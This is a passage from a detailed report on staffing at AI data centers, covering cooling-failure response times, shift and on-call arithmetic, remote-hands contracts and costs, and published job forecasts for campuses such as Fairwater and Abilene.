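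The surveys leave out outages that people prevented. Uptime has a confidential database of incidents, most of which never became outages, but Donnellan and colleagues exclude it from the analysis. Without the near misses, nobody can tell from these figures whether a site with fewer people would have more or fewer outages. CyrusOne's trouble began during planned work, while Brookhaven's staff stepped in after equipment failed. Doing less unnecessary work on live systems might prevent some errors, but cutting the crew that responds to faults could lengthen the remaining outages.

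The results may also apply poorly to AI data centers. Only 24 percent of respondents to the 2026 survey have any racks of 30 kilowatts or more, and an NVL72 rack draws several times that. According to the outage analysis, the failure rates of large AI training sites are an open question. Some of these sites were built quickly, with the limited backup typical of cryptocurrency mining, though more recent ones tend to have better protection.

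### When the cooling stops

An air-cooled hall usually has minutes to recover from a cooling failure. Uptime Institute's *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023) still described cooling failures in general as tolerable for minutes, not seconds. Dense liquid-cooled racks have much less time, because the coolant near the chips can absorb little heat compared with what the chips produce.

The time available can be estimated from the thermal mass, the energy needed to warm the equipment by one degree:

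time = thermal mass × allowed temperature rise ÷ heat produced

*Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses a heat capacity of 12,000 joules per degree for eight GPUs with their metal parts and coolant. If the coolant stops and the temperature can rise by 25°C, eight H100s producing 5,600 watts would reach the limit in about 54 seconds (12,000 × 25 ÷ 5,600). Eight 1,000-watt chips would reach it in about 38 seconds. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives a similar time, about a minute, for a 5-kilowatt module in space with the same margin.

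These figures are optimistic because they assume that heat spreads evenly through the metal and coolant, when in fact the chip heats up first. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* warns that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second. Vertiv sells backup power for cooling, so it has an interest in the warning, but Davis and Bizo also give only seconds for this type of cooling. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency* cites tests in which processors ran for about 30 seconds before slowing down. Those tests used older servers rated at up to 160 watts, so they may overstate the time for current hardware.

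Staff have more time to respond if the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, because the building's water can absorb some of the heat. A hypothetical 10 MW hall would hold about 75 racks at the 135 kilowatts that NVIDIA gives for dense racks. If the hall's loop contains 100 metric tons of water that can warm by 10°C, the water can absorb the hall's heat for about seven minutes.

| What stops | Time before computers slow down or shut off |
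|---|---|
| Coolant flow, high-power chip (Vertiv) | Under 1 second |
| Coolant flow, older servers (ASHRAE) | About 30 seconds |
| Coolant flow, eight 1,000-watt GPUs (calculated) | At most 38 seconds |
| Coolant flow, eight H100s (calculated) | At most 54 seconds |
| Chillers only, 10 MW hall (calculated) | About 7 minutes |

Nobody could save the first four, because even a technician already in the building would probably need several minutes to read the alarm, reach the right CDU and restart a pump. The standby generators might not help either, since they can take up to a minute to supply power. Only backup pumps on UPS power can keep the coolant moving. If they fail, the hardware has to shut itself off to protect the chips, and there wouldn't be time to move its jobs to other machines.

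Engineers can gain more time by storing chilled water in tanks. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) describes simulations of a complete loss of grid power. With neither stored water nor UPS power for the cooling equipment, temperatures exceeded their limits within seconds. Storage made the largest difference, and in one liquid-cooled design it kept the water entering the coolant distribution units within limits throughout the failure. The simulated water temperatures were within 0.2°C of those measured in a live test.

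With enough water, a person may have time to act, but only if there aren't too many machines to reset. At a Microsoft site in Sydney in August 2023, a lightning strike 18 miles away caused a dip in grid voltage that stopped chillers for several data centers. Thirteen chillers failed to restart automatically. The crew went up to the roofs and reset them one after another, as DCD's *Staffing levels* recounts. By the time they reached the last five, the water was so warm that the chillers' protection blocked a restart. Nearly three hours after the voltage dip, staff began shutting down the remaining equipment in two halls.

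Microsoft initially said its night crew of three was too small and raised the number to seven, according to the same trade publication's *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site*. The company later said the three included only the people available to reset chillers, and that they would have been enough if they had started with the halls producing the most heat. It also fixed the automatic restart. Four more people might have kept the halls running that night, but better instructions or working software might also have done so.

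Data center consultant John Booth told DCD that outside contractors typically offer a four-hour response. That is far too slow to prevent a shutdown in any of these cases, but it may limit how long the outage lasts. An owner who can tolerate an interrupted training run could therefore accept a smaller emergency crew than an owner who serves customers around the clock.

### What a gas plant adds at Abilene

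A site that generates its own power also needs people to run the power station. At Abilene, Cleanview used permits and satellite images to track 360 MW of gas turbines, which Crusoe finished building in January 2026. They include five GE Vernova units derived from aircraft engines and larger-framed Solar Titan turbines. Crusoe says the grid is the campus's main source of power. Cleanview expects that the turbines may power training at first and later become backup.

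Staffing depends partly on whether turbines run continuously or serve as backup. Turbines that run all the time need regular checks of fuel, lubrication, temperatures and emissions, in addition to the pump, valve and water work that Crusoe lists in its job advertisement. Backup turbines need fewer hours of maintenance, but they still have to start when the grid fails. Turbines of the GE Vernova type usually need a major overhaul of their hottest parts after about 25,000 hours, or roughly three years of continuous running, and specialist crews often do that work.

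Software controls the turbines' speed and output, and utilities already run some gas plants remotely. Assuming Crusoe kept two operators on duty at all hours, it would need about ten FTE for those posts, before counting mechanics. On-site generation could therefore add more permanent jobs than the weekly and monthly checks on 70 diesel generators. The plant could also fall under the two-person rule for high-voltage work, which doesn't cover generators used only for standby.

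Experience with large on-site power stations is still limited, and Donnellan and colleagues consider their reliability unproven, especially when data center owners run them instead of power companies. A small crew may be enough while the turbines run normally, but an owner without a dependable grid connection has less backup when something goes wrong.

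## Shifts, on-call cover and contract labor

Keeping two turbine operators on duty at all hours takes about ten full-time staff, because a year has 8,760 hours and one person works only about 1,800 of them. The same arithmetic applies to any post, meaning a position that someone has to fill at every hour. Any site staffed day and night therefore needs a minimum crew, which is the same at 10 MW as at 1,000 MW.

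### From posts to people

The number of full-time staff needed to cover a position is:

FTE = people on duty × hours of cover per year ÷ 1,800

| Cover | Hours per year | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 8 hours on weekdays | 2,080 | 1.2 |
| One person, 12 hours every day | 4,380 | 2.4 |
| One person at all hours | 8,760 | 4.9 |
| Two people at all hours | 17,520 | 9.7 |
| Three people at all hours | 26,280 | 14.6 |

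The number of full-time equivalents (FTE) needed to staff one post around the clock depends on how much leave and training people get. It is 4.4 if each person works 2,000 hours a year and 5.5 if each works 1,600.

Van Loo (2015), in *Proper Data Center Staffing is Key to Reliable Operations*, explains how a manager can calculate the number of people needed in each trade. The manager adds the yearly hours of maintenance to the yearly hours of shift cover, then divides by the hours one person is available to work in a year. Inspection rounds and alarms rarely fill a whole shift, so technicians can do some of the maintenance while on duty, which lowers the total. If the result is not a whole number, the manager can round up, hire a contractor or use overtime. Van Loo advises keeping overtime below 10 percent.

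With two people always on duty, that overtime limit makes nine the smallest workable team. Each person on a team of nine would work 1,947 hours a year, including 8 percent overtime, compared with 2,190 hours and 22 percent overtime on a team of eight. If one of the nine resigns, the team exceeds the limit until a replacement is ready to work alone.

Because the minimum is fixed, small sites need far more staff per megawatt. Keeping two people on duty at all hours takes almost 1 FTE per MW of IT power at a 10 MW site, 0.06 at the 150 MW reference cluster and 0.01 at Abilene. Large sites save labor only when the same people can cover several buildings. The Abilene figure assumes that one pair can cover the whole campus. If each of its eight buildings had its own pair, the campus would need 78 FTE, or 0.09 per MW.

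The same arithmetic applies to server repairs. The cautious estimate for the reference cluster was 20 FTE, enough to keep about four technicians busy at every hour. Covering nights would then add no staff, because the repairs would need the same number of technicians whatever their hours. At the low end of the range, 2 FTE, keeping one technician on duty around the clock would take nearly five employees, who would be busy only 41 percent of the time. The owner might prefer to let broken servers wait until morning.

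### Eight-hour and twelve-hour rotas

A post staffed around the clock in eight-hour shifts has 21 shifts a week. If each person works five, the post needs 4.2 people before anyone takes leave. Mission Critical's *Revealing the Myth of Single Person Continuous Shift Coverage* gives an example of a schedule that keeps two people on duty at all hours. Six engineers work five eight-hour shifts a week, and three work four ten-hour shifts. Together they fill 42 shifts, two for each of the 21, and the extra two hours in the longer shifts overlap with another crew. A tenth engineer covers vacation, sickness and training.

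With 12-hour shifts, four crews usually share the week, two on days and two on nights. Two patterns are common:

- In the two-two-three pattern, a crew works two shifts, has two days off, works three, has two off, works two and has three off. Every second weekend is free. If the week starts on a Monday, people work 60 hours one week and 24 the next.
- In the four-on, four-off pattern, a crew works four shifts and then has four days off. The cycle lasts eight days, so the days off move through the week.

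Both patterns average 42 hours a week, or 2,190 a year, which is 390 more than the 1,800 each technician can work after leave and training. With two people per crew, the eight technicians leave 3,120 hours a year uncovered. Filling those hours takes another 1.7 FTE, which again brings the total to 9.7. The choice of rota therefore affects technicians' sleep and weekends but hardly changes how many a site needs.

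Oracle and Crusoe both advertise shifts of up to 12 hours at Abilene. *Data center staff on-site* (Ascierto, 2021) describes a very large site, leased mostly to cloud and internet companies, that uses both 12-hour and eight-hour shifts. Generalist technicians work the 12-hour shifts, running the plant and responding to emergencies. The eight-hour day shift has more engineers, who handle customers' projects and help the technicians when needed.

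Night work and long runs of shifts raise the risk of mistakes. Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker's 2003 review of industrial studies, *Shift work, safety and productivity*, found that the risk of accidents and injuries was about 30 percent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, and about 36 percent higher on the fourth night in a row than on the first. This favors the two-two-three pattern, which never has more than three nights in a row. However, a technician watching alarms on a quiet night may make different mistakes from the industrial workers in these studies.

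Direct evidence from data centers is limited. Van Loo describes one site where the staff were very qualified but too few. Overtime went far beyond 10 percent, and the staff showed signs of fatigue. He also attributes 39 percent of the incidents in Uptime's confidential database to operations, a category that includes fatigue, ignorance of a system and failure to follow procedures. He doesn't give a separate figure for fatigue.

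### How many people should be on site

Uptime Institute rates data centers in four tiers. In a Tier III site, staff can take any piece of power or cooling equipment out of service for planned work without interrupting the computers. A Tier IV site can also keep running if any one piece fails unexpectedly. Uptime's voluntary *Data Center Site Infrastructure Tier Standard* (2010) sets out how owners should staff such sites, with more people at higher tiers. Its levels of staff presence convert to FTE as follows.

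| Staff presence | FTE |
|---|---|
| An employee or vendor who oversees the plant full or part time | Up to 1 |
| An employee or vendor on site for one shift, five days a week | 1.2 |
| At least one qualified person at all hours | 4.9 |
| Two qualified facilities people on every shift | 9.7 |

The standard uses "FTE" for a person present on a shift, so its "1 qualified FTE" at all hours is nearly five FTE as defined here. Van Loo reports that Uptime recommends one to two qualified operators at all hours for Tier III and IV sites. Neither document bases the number on the site's megawatts. The standard also leaves out security, and each guard post staffed around the clock adds another 4.9 FTE.

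Each shift needs qualified people as well as enough people. Van Loo describes a site with two or three people on every shift, more than Uptime usually sees, where only two people on the entire staff were qualified to operate the equipment. The others normally did less critical jobs and had to call someone in when they found a problem on their rounds. In Uptime's assessments, 7 percent of data centers had too few people, and twice as many had people without the right qualifications.

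Mission Critical, a trade magazine, argues that one person per shift is too few at any critical site. A lone technician can't safely do many electrical jobs, work at height or enter confined spaces, and often has to wait for a colleague to drive in. With two people, one can read the steps of a procedure and check that the other doesn't skip or repeat any. The magazine recommends a team of 15, with ten shift engineers and five managers, coordinators and support staff. A site with only a weekday shift would need six to eight people.

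Mission Critical also says that a second person can pay for themselves by taking over work that contractors now do. That depends on how much suitable work there is. Two people on duty around the clock provide 17,520 hours of labor a year, and inspecting and test-running the reference site's 70 diesel generators would take about a tenth of that time. Work on batteries, pumps and chillers would fill more of it, but some of that work needs specialists.

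The value of people on site also depends on how often they stop an incident from becoming an outage. In Van Loo's breakdown of the near misses in Uptime's database, spare equipment accounted for 38 percent of the avoided incidents, while good maintenance and technicians who noticed problems early together accounted for 42 percent. This supports having skilled staff, but it doesn't show how much a night shift adds, because a day crew could do most of the maintenance. Uptime sells staffing assessments, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

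### Leaving nights to people on call

An owner can avoid most of the extra staffing needed for round-the-clock cover by having technicians on call at home. In a hypothetical example, keeping one technician on site for 12 hours every day takes 2.4 FTE. Calling someone in for four hours two nights a week adds 416 hours a year, or 0.2 FTE. The total is 2.7 FTE, compared with 4.9 for someone on site at all hours. The saving in money is smaller because employers usually pay people for being on call.

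Van Loo describes a site that went further, where qualified technicians came in two or three days a week to do maintenance and nobody made regular rounds. Security guards watched the alarms and phoned a technician when one went off. The owner relied on spare equipment to carry the load until the technician arrived. Van Loo warns that automated systems may correct a single fault, but one fault often leads to others, and then someone has to step in.

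How much it matters whether technicians are on site or on call depends on what has failed. A rack that loses coolant flow fails too quickly for even a technician in the next room to save it. On-site staff make more difference in slower failures, such as the one in Sydney, where a larger crew might have restarted the chillers in time. They also help the site recover sooner.

Ascierto expected managers to move gradually toward on-call cover, and found that more technicians were already looking after several sites instead of one. But the managers of the large leased site she describes expected to keep some staff there at all hours, because their contracts with customers required it. Such contracts typically promise a level of service. Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, promises in its contract for US federal customers that a cabinet with two power circuits will lose power for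 less than 26 seconds a month. If it fails to meet this, it gives the customer a credit, which for a ten-hour outage would be about a third of the month's power charge for the affected cabinets. An owner who runs its own training cluster owes no such credits and can decide how much downtime to accept.

### How a remote-hands job works

Equinix sells remote hands to its colocation customers under the name Smart Hands, which covers tasks such as checking cables and replacing disk drives, memory and switch cards (Equinix, *Smart Hands*).

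Equinix doesn't monitor customers' equipment, so a customer whose server needs a new memory module has to discover the fault. One of its employees with permission to order then submits a request through Equinix's website. The contract limits technicians to looking at and handling hardware, following the customer's express instructions. They don't support software or access the customer's data. Equinix can also ask for more detailed instructions in writing, according to Law Insider's *Smart Hands Sample Clauses*.

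The request then joins a queue. Equinix's *Turnaround Times* gives a standard target of 36 hours at sites with staff around the clock and 4.5 business days elsewhere. Complex jobs can take longer. A customer can pay extra for faster service but has to ask at least two hours ahead, and Equinix may propose a different time if nobody is free. According to Equinix's *Smart Hands FAQs*, urgent trouble tickets are only for loss or degradation of service, so a customer can't use one to skip the queue for the broken server.

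Usually one technician does the work and records the time. Equinix bills in half-hour steps, so it charges an hour for four small tasks that take 55 minutes in total. The customer then gets a survey about the job.

EdgeConneX's *Professional On-Site Assistance* (2023) offers a response within four hours, but only for simple tasks that need no tools, on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Flexential's *Remote Hands* (2022) asks customers to schedule any job longer than an hour two weeks ahead. Flexential answers the phone at all hours, but even high-priority requests depend on staff availability. 365 Data Centers' *Remote Hands Policy* (2024) routes all requests through one service center, which escalates them in a fixed order until someone solves the problem. Customers who prepay for hours get guaranteed response times.

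These waits would be tolerable for much of a training cluster's repair work. At the hypothetical rate of ten broken servers a day, a 36-hour wait per visit would keep 15 of the reference cluster's 12,500 servers out of service at any time, or about 23 if repairs averaged 1.5 visits. Both figures are less than 0.2 percent of the cluster. The waits would be much harder to accept for a network switch or cooling unit that many servers share. Equinix also intends Smart Hands for small and medium jobs, so a cluster with dozens of hardware faults a day would need its own technicians.

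### What remote hands costs, and who pays for mistakes

Published hourly prices are similar. QTS and Flexential both operate data centers across the US.

| Company | Price per hour | Billing |
|---|---|---|
| QTS | $200, or $180 with a subscription | 15-minute steps, plus $400 for an urgent job |
| Flexential | $200 in 2022; $220 on another price sheet | One-hour minimum, then 15-minute steps |

According to *Remote Hands Support*, Expedient's colocation subscription covers jobs of up to 30 minutes. Equinix shows customers an estimate before they submit an order and discounts hours bought in advance. Its *Support Plan Packages* lists monthly discounts from 15 percent for up to ten hours to 40 percent for more than 500. Customers who prepay for a year's hours get 5 to 30 percent off. Unused hours on monthly plans expire at the end of the month or one month later, depending on the plan.

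Remote hands is expensive for a customer who needs it constantly. At $180 an hour, 1,800 hours cost $324,000, far more than a technician's salary. The cautious estimate for the reference cluster is 35,700 hours of repair work a year, which would cost $6.4 million at the same rate.

For occasional work, remote hands are much cheaper than employing a crew. If a technician costs an employer $120,000 a year including benefits, keeping one on site at all hours would cost about $584,000 a year. The same money would buy 3,244 hours of remote hands at $180 an hour, or about nine hours a day. A customer with less work than that would save money by using the site's technicians, as long as it could accept the wait.

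The customer also carries most of the risk. Under the federal contract, Equinix's liability for a Smart Hands job can't exceed the fee for that job, and Equinix doesn't pay for lost revenue or lost data. At prices like those in the table, if a technician ruined an eight-GPU server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars during a one-hour job, the customer could recover only a couple of hundred dollars. The contract also excuses either side from failures caused by a labor strike, and the customer can't cancel because of one.

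A clause in Law Insider's *Remote Assistance Services Sample Clauses* lets the site's staff decline an instruction that they don't understand or think is wrong, provided they explain their concerns. They can then wait until the customer resolves them. Under the same clause, the company is liable only for gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

The operator can act without the customer's instructions in a few situations. Under Equinix's federal contract, a customer whose equipment creates a fire hazard or interferes with other customers has at most an hour to stop the problem, propose an acceptable plan or authorize Equinix to act. After that, Equinix can take reasonable steps itself, including suspending service.

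### Outside crews for power and cooling

Most data center owners also rely on contractors for the electrical and cooling plant. Ascierto reports that even before the pandemic, most on-site technicians left major preventive maintenance to outside vendors. At the large leased site, vendors did all of it. The site's own technicians monitored the plant, switched equipment off and isolated it before the vendors began, and escorted them while they worked.

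Outsourcing reduces the work of the site's staff but does not eliminate it, because an employee must stay with a visiting crew while it works unless the crew is qualified to work alone. Uptime Institute's *Management and Operations Guideline* says that the training vendors need depends on whether they are escorted at all times. It also calls for formal contracts that specify the scope of work, required qualifications, call-in procedure and maximum response time. DatacenterDynamics' *Ensuring Critical Facility Operations Success* recommends that contractors sign the site's work rules on arrival, in front of the employee who will escort them.

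Some owners go further and hire a property-services company, such as CBRE or JLL, to supply the whole facilities team. Each post still takes 4.9 FTE, but the contractor can save labor by sharing managers, specialists and relief staff among several nearby sites. Contract workers fill about half of the jobs in a typical Virginia data center.

Uptime's 2010 standard distinguishes maintaining equipment from operating it. A contractor may service a chiller or test a breaker, but the standard calls for a site policy that only the site's own staff make changes to the power and cooling systems, both in normal conditions and in emergencies. An outside electrician at such a site has to wait for a staff member to move the load to another circuit. If nobody qualified is on duty, a contractor who arrives within four hours may still be unable to start.

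### Equipment makers and leased buildings

Server makers sell repair contracts too, often with a choice of a visit within four hours or on the next business day. These times cover only the technician's arrival, and the repair can take much longer if parts are slow to come, as they were at SAKURAONE. An operator can shorten the wait by keeping spares on site and training its own technicians to fit them, if the warranty allows it. It may still need the manufacturer for firmware, diagnostic tools and repairs to parts that technicians can't open in the field.

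A computer maker may also act as a middleman between its customers and another company's technicians. HPE's *Service Description* covers a service in which HPE provides space in another company's data center. Customers can pay for remote hands by the hour, with a one-hour minimum, or pay a monthly standby fee in advance to lower the hourly rate.

AI cloud companies, which rent out GPUs, often lease the buildings that hold them. In 2025, CoreWeave ran many of its GPUs in data centers leased from Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that had converted its sites. The landlord's staff typically look after the power and cooling, and the tenant's staff repair the servers. The tenant is free to add hardware technicians, but it can't add workers in the chiller plant unless the lease gives it a say in staffing.

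Each company also controls something that the others need. If coolant leaks inside a server at Abilene, engineers first have to move OpenAI's work to other machines. Oracle's technicians can open the rack, but shutting off the coolant may require Crusoe, and the replacement tray may have to come from the manufacturer. An outside electrician or server technician can speed up one of these steps, but finishing the repair still takes building access, control of the software, authority over the cooling and a working spare part. A contractor normally has none of these without permission.

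## How many people AI data centers employ

Published job figures for large AI campuses mostly fall between 0.4 and 1.5 permanent jobs per megawatt. On the cautious estimate, server repair accounts for 0.13 FTE per MW of IT power, so most people on site must be doing other work. The job figures are hard to compare because few are counts of people at work. Most are forecasts made before a site opened, and some are legal minimums from agreements with local governments.

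### A headcount at Microsoft's Wisconsin site

In April 2026, Microsoft started up the first facility at Fairwater, its AI campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported nearly 550 full-time employees on site. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) puts the facility's IT power at 369 MW, which works out to about 1.5 full-time employees per MW.

Fairwater's rack count has to be estimated. Abilene's first building has about 50,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI counts as 127,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, Fairwater's 446,000 H100-equivalents would be about 176,000 GPUs, or 2,440 racks of 72 GPUs each. Fairwater would then have 0.23 jobs per rack, or one for every four or five racks. Counting storage and network racks would lower the number of jobs per rack.

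Fairwater is also a rare case where a forecast can be compared with a later count. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) projected about 500 employees and contractors at the first data center by the end of 2026. The June count, six months before that date, was already 10 percent higher. This is weak evidence about the accuracy of longer-range forecasts, because Microsoft was looking only 14 months ahead and, according to WPR (2025), had already begun hiring.

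The two figures may also cover different people. In May 2026, NBC 26's *Microsoft begins limited operations at first Wisconsin data center facility* reported that Microsoft had hired about 375 people full-time and expected another 125. Ordinary hiring probably can't explain a rise from 375 to 550 within weeks, so the June number may include contractors' staff whom the May number left out.

### Abilene, from 57 jobs to 1,700

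Job figures for the Abilene campus range from 57 to nearly 1,700. In January 2025, Bloomberg reported that city documents required the project to create at least 57 full-time jobs with an average wage of $57,600. The city also gave the project an 85 percent property tax discount for two decades. The 57 jobs were a binding minimum, which a company has good reason to keep low, and not a prediction of how many people would work there.

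Crusoe told Bloomberg that it expected more than 100 full-time jobs, including data center technicians, turbine operators and maintenance workers. The Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's agency for attracting employers, expected 100 jobs from the first phase alone, a 200 MW data center in two buildings.

The project then grew to eight buildings. In May 2025, Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) raised the forecast to 400 direct jobs, with a minimum of 50 per building. The agency described its targets as "intentionally conservative" in an award application that summer, *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025). A Texas Observer columnist put the number of promised permanent positions at 357. That equals 57 plus 50 for each of the six added buildings, which suggests that the original minimum covered only the first two.

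In September 2025, Oracle forecast nearly 1,700 ongoing jobs on site. This figure covered the eight buildings and a possible 600 MW expansion nearby.

All three figures can therefore be true. The project had to create at least 57 jobs, Crusoe expected more than 100 at an early stage, and Oracle expected nearly 1,700 at a much larger complex. But the difference in size explains only part of the increase. The first two buildings have 206 MW of IT power, and the campus and expansion together would have had about 1,424 MW. At Crusoe's ratio of roughly 0.5 jobs per MW, the larger complex would have about 690 jobs, and Oracle's forecast is about 2.5 times that. Crusoe said "more than" 100, and Oracle may have included contractors or technicians whom Crusoe left out. Optimism could also explain some of the difference.

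Hunt, McAfee and Walden (2026), in *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*, report that by August 2026 Oracle expected 1,000 long-term jobs at Abilene. This is 700 fewer than its earlier forecast, probably because Oracle no longer counts workers at the expansion site, which Microsoft has since acquired, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026). Both forecasts come to 1.2 jobs per MW.

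### Forecasts for other campuses

BorderPlex Digital Assets and Stack Infrastructure, the builders of Oracle's Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico, predicted up to 750 permanent jobs. In January 2026 Oracle raised the forecast to 1,500, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Oracle doubles Project Jupiter job projections*. A spokesperson said that AI data centers need "a much larger team" to run the electrical, mechanical, server and network equipment, and that Oracle would also hire for supply chain and physical security.

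However, Oracle's September 2025 fact sheet had already listed more than 1,500 jobs for New Mexico, about four months before the announcement. The doubling therefore mostly reflects a change from the builders' estimate to the tenant's. A builder may not know how many technicians its tenant will need. The campus will also include two gas-fired power systems, which need their own operators.

Oracle's other forecasts have a similar ratio of jobs to power capacity. It expects more than 1,600 jobs in Shackelford County, Texas, where Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects 1,400 MW. Rumage gives 1,000 long-term jobs for a 1 GW Stargate site in Wisconsin.

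Oracle's overall total is harder to reconcile with the forecasts for individual sites. In *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, Pitcock (2026), a senior vice president at Oracle, expects nearly 8,000 operating jobs across Michigan, New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin. The forecasts for Abilene, Shackelford, New Mexico and Wisconsin add up to about 5,100, or 5,800 with the older Abilene figure. That leaves at least 2,200 for Michigan and any other sites in those states. The Michigan campus is unlikely to account for all of the remaining jobs, because it needs only 2,500 to 3,000 construction workers, fewer than the others. Pitcock may be including later growth.

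Google's forecasts are lower. It expects its 500 MW campus in Kansas City to create 200 permanent full-time jobs, or 0.4 per MW. If the 500 MW includes cooling and other overhead, the ratio is about 0.5 jobs per MW of IT power.

Some announcements don't allow a ratio for a single site. Microsoft employed 325 people across all its Texas data centers, according to a company report from April 2024 that Bloomberg cites, and expected 791 employees and contractors by the end of 2026. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, collects several more:

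- Meta expects more than 300 employees at its $10 billion site in El Paso, Texas, after a construction peak of more than 4,000.
- Amazon expects 750 full-time positions at three planned campuses in northwest Louisiana and 2,000 jobs across all its Mississippi data centers.
- Microsoft expects "hundreds" of operating jobs at a 2 GW site in Pecos, Texas. If that means fewer than 1,000, the ratio is below 0.5 per MW.

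The table compares only those sites with published power figures. The figures are IT power for Fairwater and Abilene, projected capacity for Shackelford, and the campus's advertised size for Kansas City and Stargate Wisconsin. For New Mexico, the figure is the capacity of the gas plants in the permit applications, which is probably well above what the computers will use, so the ratio per MW of IT power there would be higher.

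| Site | Power (MW) | Permanent jobs | Jobs per MW | Jobs per rack | Type and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, first facility | 369 | 550 | 1.5 | 0.23 | Count, June 2026 | Microsoft |
| Fairwater, two facilities | 737 | 800 | 1.1 | 0.16 | Forecast, June 2026 | Microsoft |
| Abilene, two buildings | 206 | 57 | 0.3 | 0.04 | Legal minimum, January 2025 | Bloomberg |
| Abilene, two buildings | 206 | More than 100 | 0.5 | 0.07 | Forecast, January 2025 | Bloomberg |
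| Abilene, eight buildings | 824 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.07 | Forecast, May 2025 | Development Corporation of Abilene |
| Abilene and expansion | 1,424 | 1,700 | 1.2 | – | Forecast, September 2025 | Oracle |
| Abilene, eight buildings | 824 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.18 | Forecast, August 2026 | Hunt and colleagues |
| Shackelford County | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1.1 | – | Forecast, September 2025 | Oracle |
| Stargate Wisconsin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | – | Forecast, January 2026 | Rumage |
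| Google Kansas City | 500 | 200 | 0.4 | – | Forecast, January 2026 | Rumage |
| Project Jupiter, builders | 2,800 | 750 | 0.3 | – | Forecast, 2025 | Albuquerque Journal |
| Project Jupiter, Oracle | 2,800 | 1,500 | 0.5 | – | Forecast, January 2026 | Albuquerque Journal |

The rack figures assume 72 GPUs per rack and, at Abilene, 50,000 GPUs in every building.

### What Virginia's auditors found

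Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, estimates that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, or one for every 5,000 square feet. Some distribution centers have one worker for every 650 square feet.

About half of the 50 workers are employed directly by the data center company, or by the tenant if the building is a colocation site. They include managers, engineers, technicians and maintenance staff. The other half are contract workers who work on site full time, such as electricians, pipefitters and security guards. A forecast that counts only direct employees could therefore miss about half of the workforce.

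The figure of 50 comes from interviews with industry representatives, so it's an informed estimate rather than a payroll count. JLARC's statewide numbers fit the split between employees and contractors. JLARC estimates more than 8,000 full-time jobs in the 2023 fiscal year, including contractors, and a separate economic model estimates 4,400 direct employees.

Virginia's data centers provide about 8,000 jobs and use about 5,050 MW, or 1.6 jobs per MW. The 5,050 MW covers whole sites, so the ratio per MW of IT power is higher, at about 2. Most of these buildings are older and smaller than those on the new AI campuses. If a typical building employs 50 people, 8,000 jobs would mean about 160 buildings using an average of 32 MW each. A building at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power and about twice the floor area of JLARC's typical building.

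A common rule of thumb is 50 workers per building, but it is a poor guide to the largest AI sites. George Mason University (2026) still used it in September 2026, and NBC 26 reported it as Microsoft's general figure for staff and vendors. The Real Deal's *Cloudburst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026) reports a similar ratio at CloudBurst, a planned campus where county documents forecast 480 jobs in 10 to 12 buildings, or 40 to 48 per building. However, the first facility at Microsoft's Fairwater site has 11 times as many workers as the company's general figure.

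### How a few hundred jobs become thousands

The most inflated job figures usually include people who work elsewhere. The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025) estimates that the eight Abilene buildings will support 2,350 ongoing jobs. That estimate includes multiplier effects, meaning jobs at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where workers spend their wages. The development corporation forecast 400 direct jobs for the same buildings, about a sixth as many.

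"Direct jobs" can cover very different groups of workers. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026) counts 49,000 direct jobs in Virginia's data center industry in 2024, about six times JLARC's estimate for the previous year. Growth can't explain the gap, since PwC's count rises only 2 percent in a year. PwC probably includes jobs across a much broader industry, not just those in data center buildings. Its total for Virginia, including indirect jobs and effects from other states, is 201,100.

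Averages per site have the same problem. *Inside a multibillion dollar AI data center* (Goldman and Rapp, 2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce figure of fewer than 200 local jobs at a typical data center. *How Many Jobs Does a Data Center Create?* (Jones, 2026) gives the exact number as 157 and notes that it includes supply-chain jobs. Jones works for a company that sells hiring software, but the inclusion of those jobs would explain why the Chamber's number is higher than JLARC's 50.

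Construction figures mix daily headcounts with totals over time. In 2025 Microsoft forecast a peak of more than 2,960 construction jobs in Wisconsin, and in 2026 it thanked nearly 10,000 workers who had contributed over two years. These figures can both be right because each trade is on site for only part of the project. Abilene had 6,400 construction workers a day in September 2025, while *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026) gives up to 9,000 on site to date. An announcement that adds construction jobs to permanent ones can make a site look like a far larger employer than it will be.

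Companies have an incentive to publish high job numbers when they want public support. CloudBurst's county approved about $500 million in tax breaks, or roughly $1 million per forecast job. Companies have the opposite incentive when they agree to a binding minimum, such as Abilene's 57 jobs. The best evidence is a count taken after opening that specifies which employers it includes, and even Microsoft's June figure doesn't fully meet that standard.

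### What the other workers do

At 0.13 FTE per MW, server repair at Fairwater would take 48 of the 550 workers. If all the other 502 filled round-the-clock posts, about 100 would be on duty at any moment. That is hard to believe for one facility. Many of them probably work weekday shifts or do temporary work related to the opening.

Early hiring at Abilene supports the estimate that repairs account for a small share of jobs. Data Center Dynamics found at least 35 openings for technicians on Oracle's jobs site, and several more for night technicians. If these were for the first two buildings, they come to about 0.17 per MW, close to the repair estimate, and make up about a third of the 100 jobs forecast for that phase. The match could be partly coincidence, because Oracle may have hired more technicians later and technicians also install equipment.

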